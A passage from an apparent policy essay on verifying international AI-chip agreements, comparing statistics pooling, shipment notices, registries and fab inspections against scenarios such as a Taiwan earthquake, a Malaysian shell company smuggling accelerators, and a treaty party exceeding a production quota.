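| China | Possibly join, if nobody named companies | Refuse to help enforce American controls | Refuse a registry run from Washington | Accept only under a treaty that bound the United States equally |
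| Taiwan | Join, if the totals hid TSMC's output | Join, partly for the recognition | Join, if customers' names stayed secret | Fear for TSMC's secrets, and want security promises in return |
| Malaysia | Join, to protect its packaging industry | Join, to learn who imports AI chips | Join, if its own officials did the audits | Accept, since it has no advanced fabs to expose |
| United States | Join | Prefer receiving notices to sending them | Prefer to run the registry itself | Refuse unless China accepted the same |

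Taiwan would need special treatment in a formal treaty. The draft superintelligence agreement points to a precedent in nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States. China has tolerated that arrangement for decades.

The most common objection to the project is that China won't join a system built to restrain it. The objection holds for anything that feeds directly into American export licences. Belfield also thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. He argues that his proposed agreement would at least give Beijing a way to regain access to advanced chips if it could show it used them safely. That offer is worth less since Washington began considering licences for the H200, and Chinese officials have been slow to let even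 those chips in.

Governments could promise never to use monitoring data for export controls, but officials who have read a customer's name can't forget it. The promise is most believable for statistics that contain no names, so those are the best place to start with China. Beijing would want the other governments to report on the same terms, and might also want some relief from existing controls. Without China, governments could still use a registry to catch smugglers in Malaysia, but they couldn't use it to verify a treaty on AI.

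### An earthquake in Taiwan

Suppose an earthquake stops half of TSMC's 3-nanometre production for three months and also closes a Taiwanese fab that makes car chips. Pooled statistics would help carmakers most, by showing which fabs elsewhere made similar chips and had spare capacity, and roughly how long the world's stocks would last.

Quarterly figures would be too old to use in an emergency, so the governments would have to agree in advance on a special survey, with answers due in perhaps 48 hours. Speed matters even if the damage is small, because early, credible news of a quick recovery can stop buyers from ordering twice what they need and creating a shortage themselves. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, for example, TSMC had more than 70 per cent of its machines working again within ten hours.

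The statistics on the 3-nanometre chips would mostly confirm that no other foundry could make up the loss. Governments could use them to decide who should get fewer chips, but Washington and Beijing would probably disagree about that. Shipment notices and a registry would add little, because they cover finished accelerators. Inspectors at the fab could report on the repairs, but TSMC's customers would be asking the company for the same information.

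### A shell company in Malaysia

A shell company in Kuala Lumpur orders 2,000 accelerators from a Taiwanese server builder, gives an address in Johor, and plans to send them on to China. At $40,000 each, the accelerators are worth $80 million, which is far too little to stand out in trade statistics.

A notice from Taiwan would give Malaysian officials a chance to stop the shipment. They could ask the electricity company whether the address had the 4 megawatts that 2,000 accelerators need. An empty office would fail that test, but a smuggler with a real, half-empty data centre would pass. A smuggler who declared the servers as ordinary computer parts would avoid the notice, though customs would then have a simple reason to seize any accelerators it found.

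The registry would be the main defence after delivery, provided the auditors chose their sample well. If Malaysia had 500,000 registered accelerators, the missing 2,000 would be 0.4 per cent of them. Auditors picking chips at random nationwide would need about 750 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one missing. If they instead checked one chip from every new buyer, a single visit would expose this company. They would have to make the chip identify itself, because smugglers can copy labels.

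Fab inspections wouldn't help, since the fab did nothing wrong. None of the four designs would catch a company that kept the chips in Johor and rented them to a forbidden customer.

### A broken production limit

Suppose a treaty limits each party to a million accelerators a year, and one party makes 1.2 million for its own use. The draft superintelligence agreement would allow such yearly limits, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose national quotas, citing OPEC's limits on oil production as one model. Like OPEC's limits, these quotas would tend to raise prices. Companies that agreed on quotas privately would risk prosecution, so governments would have to impose them by law.

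The cheating government would report a million chips to the statistical pool, and secret sharing would correctly add that false figure to the total. The extra chips would never cross a border, so they would not appear in any notice, and nobody would enter them in a registry. Auditors would find every registered chip where it should be.

Inspectors at the fab would have a much better chance. On the earlier assumptions for Huawei's Ascend 950, a fab needs 50,000 wafers to make a million accelerators at a yield of 35 per cent. It could make the other 200,000 from 10,000 undeclared wafers, which would fill 400 carrier boxes. Inspectors who monitored the gates and the wafer suppliers' deliveries would probably notice them.

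A fab could cheat more cleverly by using only the declared 50,000 wafers and understating its yield. If the true yield were 42 per cent instead of the declared 35, they would produce 1.2 million accelerators. The wafer count would balance, but the fab would have about 500,000 fewer rejected dies than its declared yield implied. Inspectors could discover this only by counting and testing the rejects.

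Inspectors would also need to count the rejects often. If they counted every quarter and the extra production was spread evenly over the year, the party would already have 50,000 undeclared accelerators by the first count. If it made them in a fab it had never declared, inspectors would not detect them by counting rejects at its other fabs.
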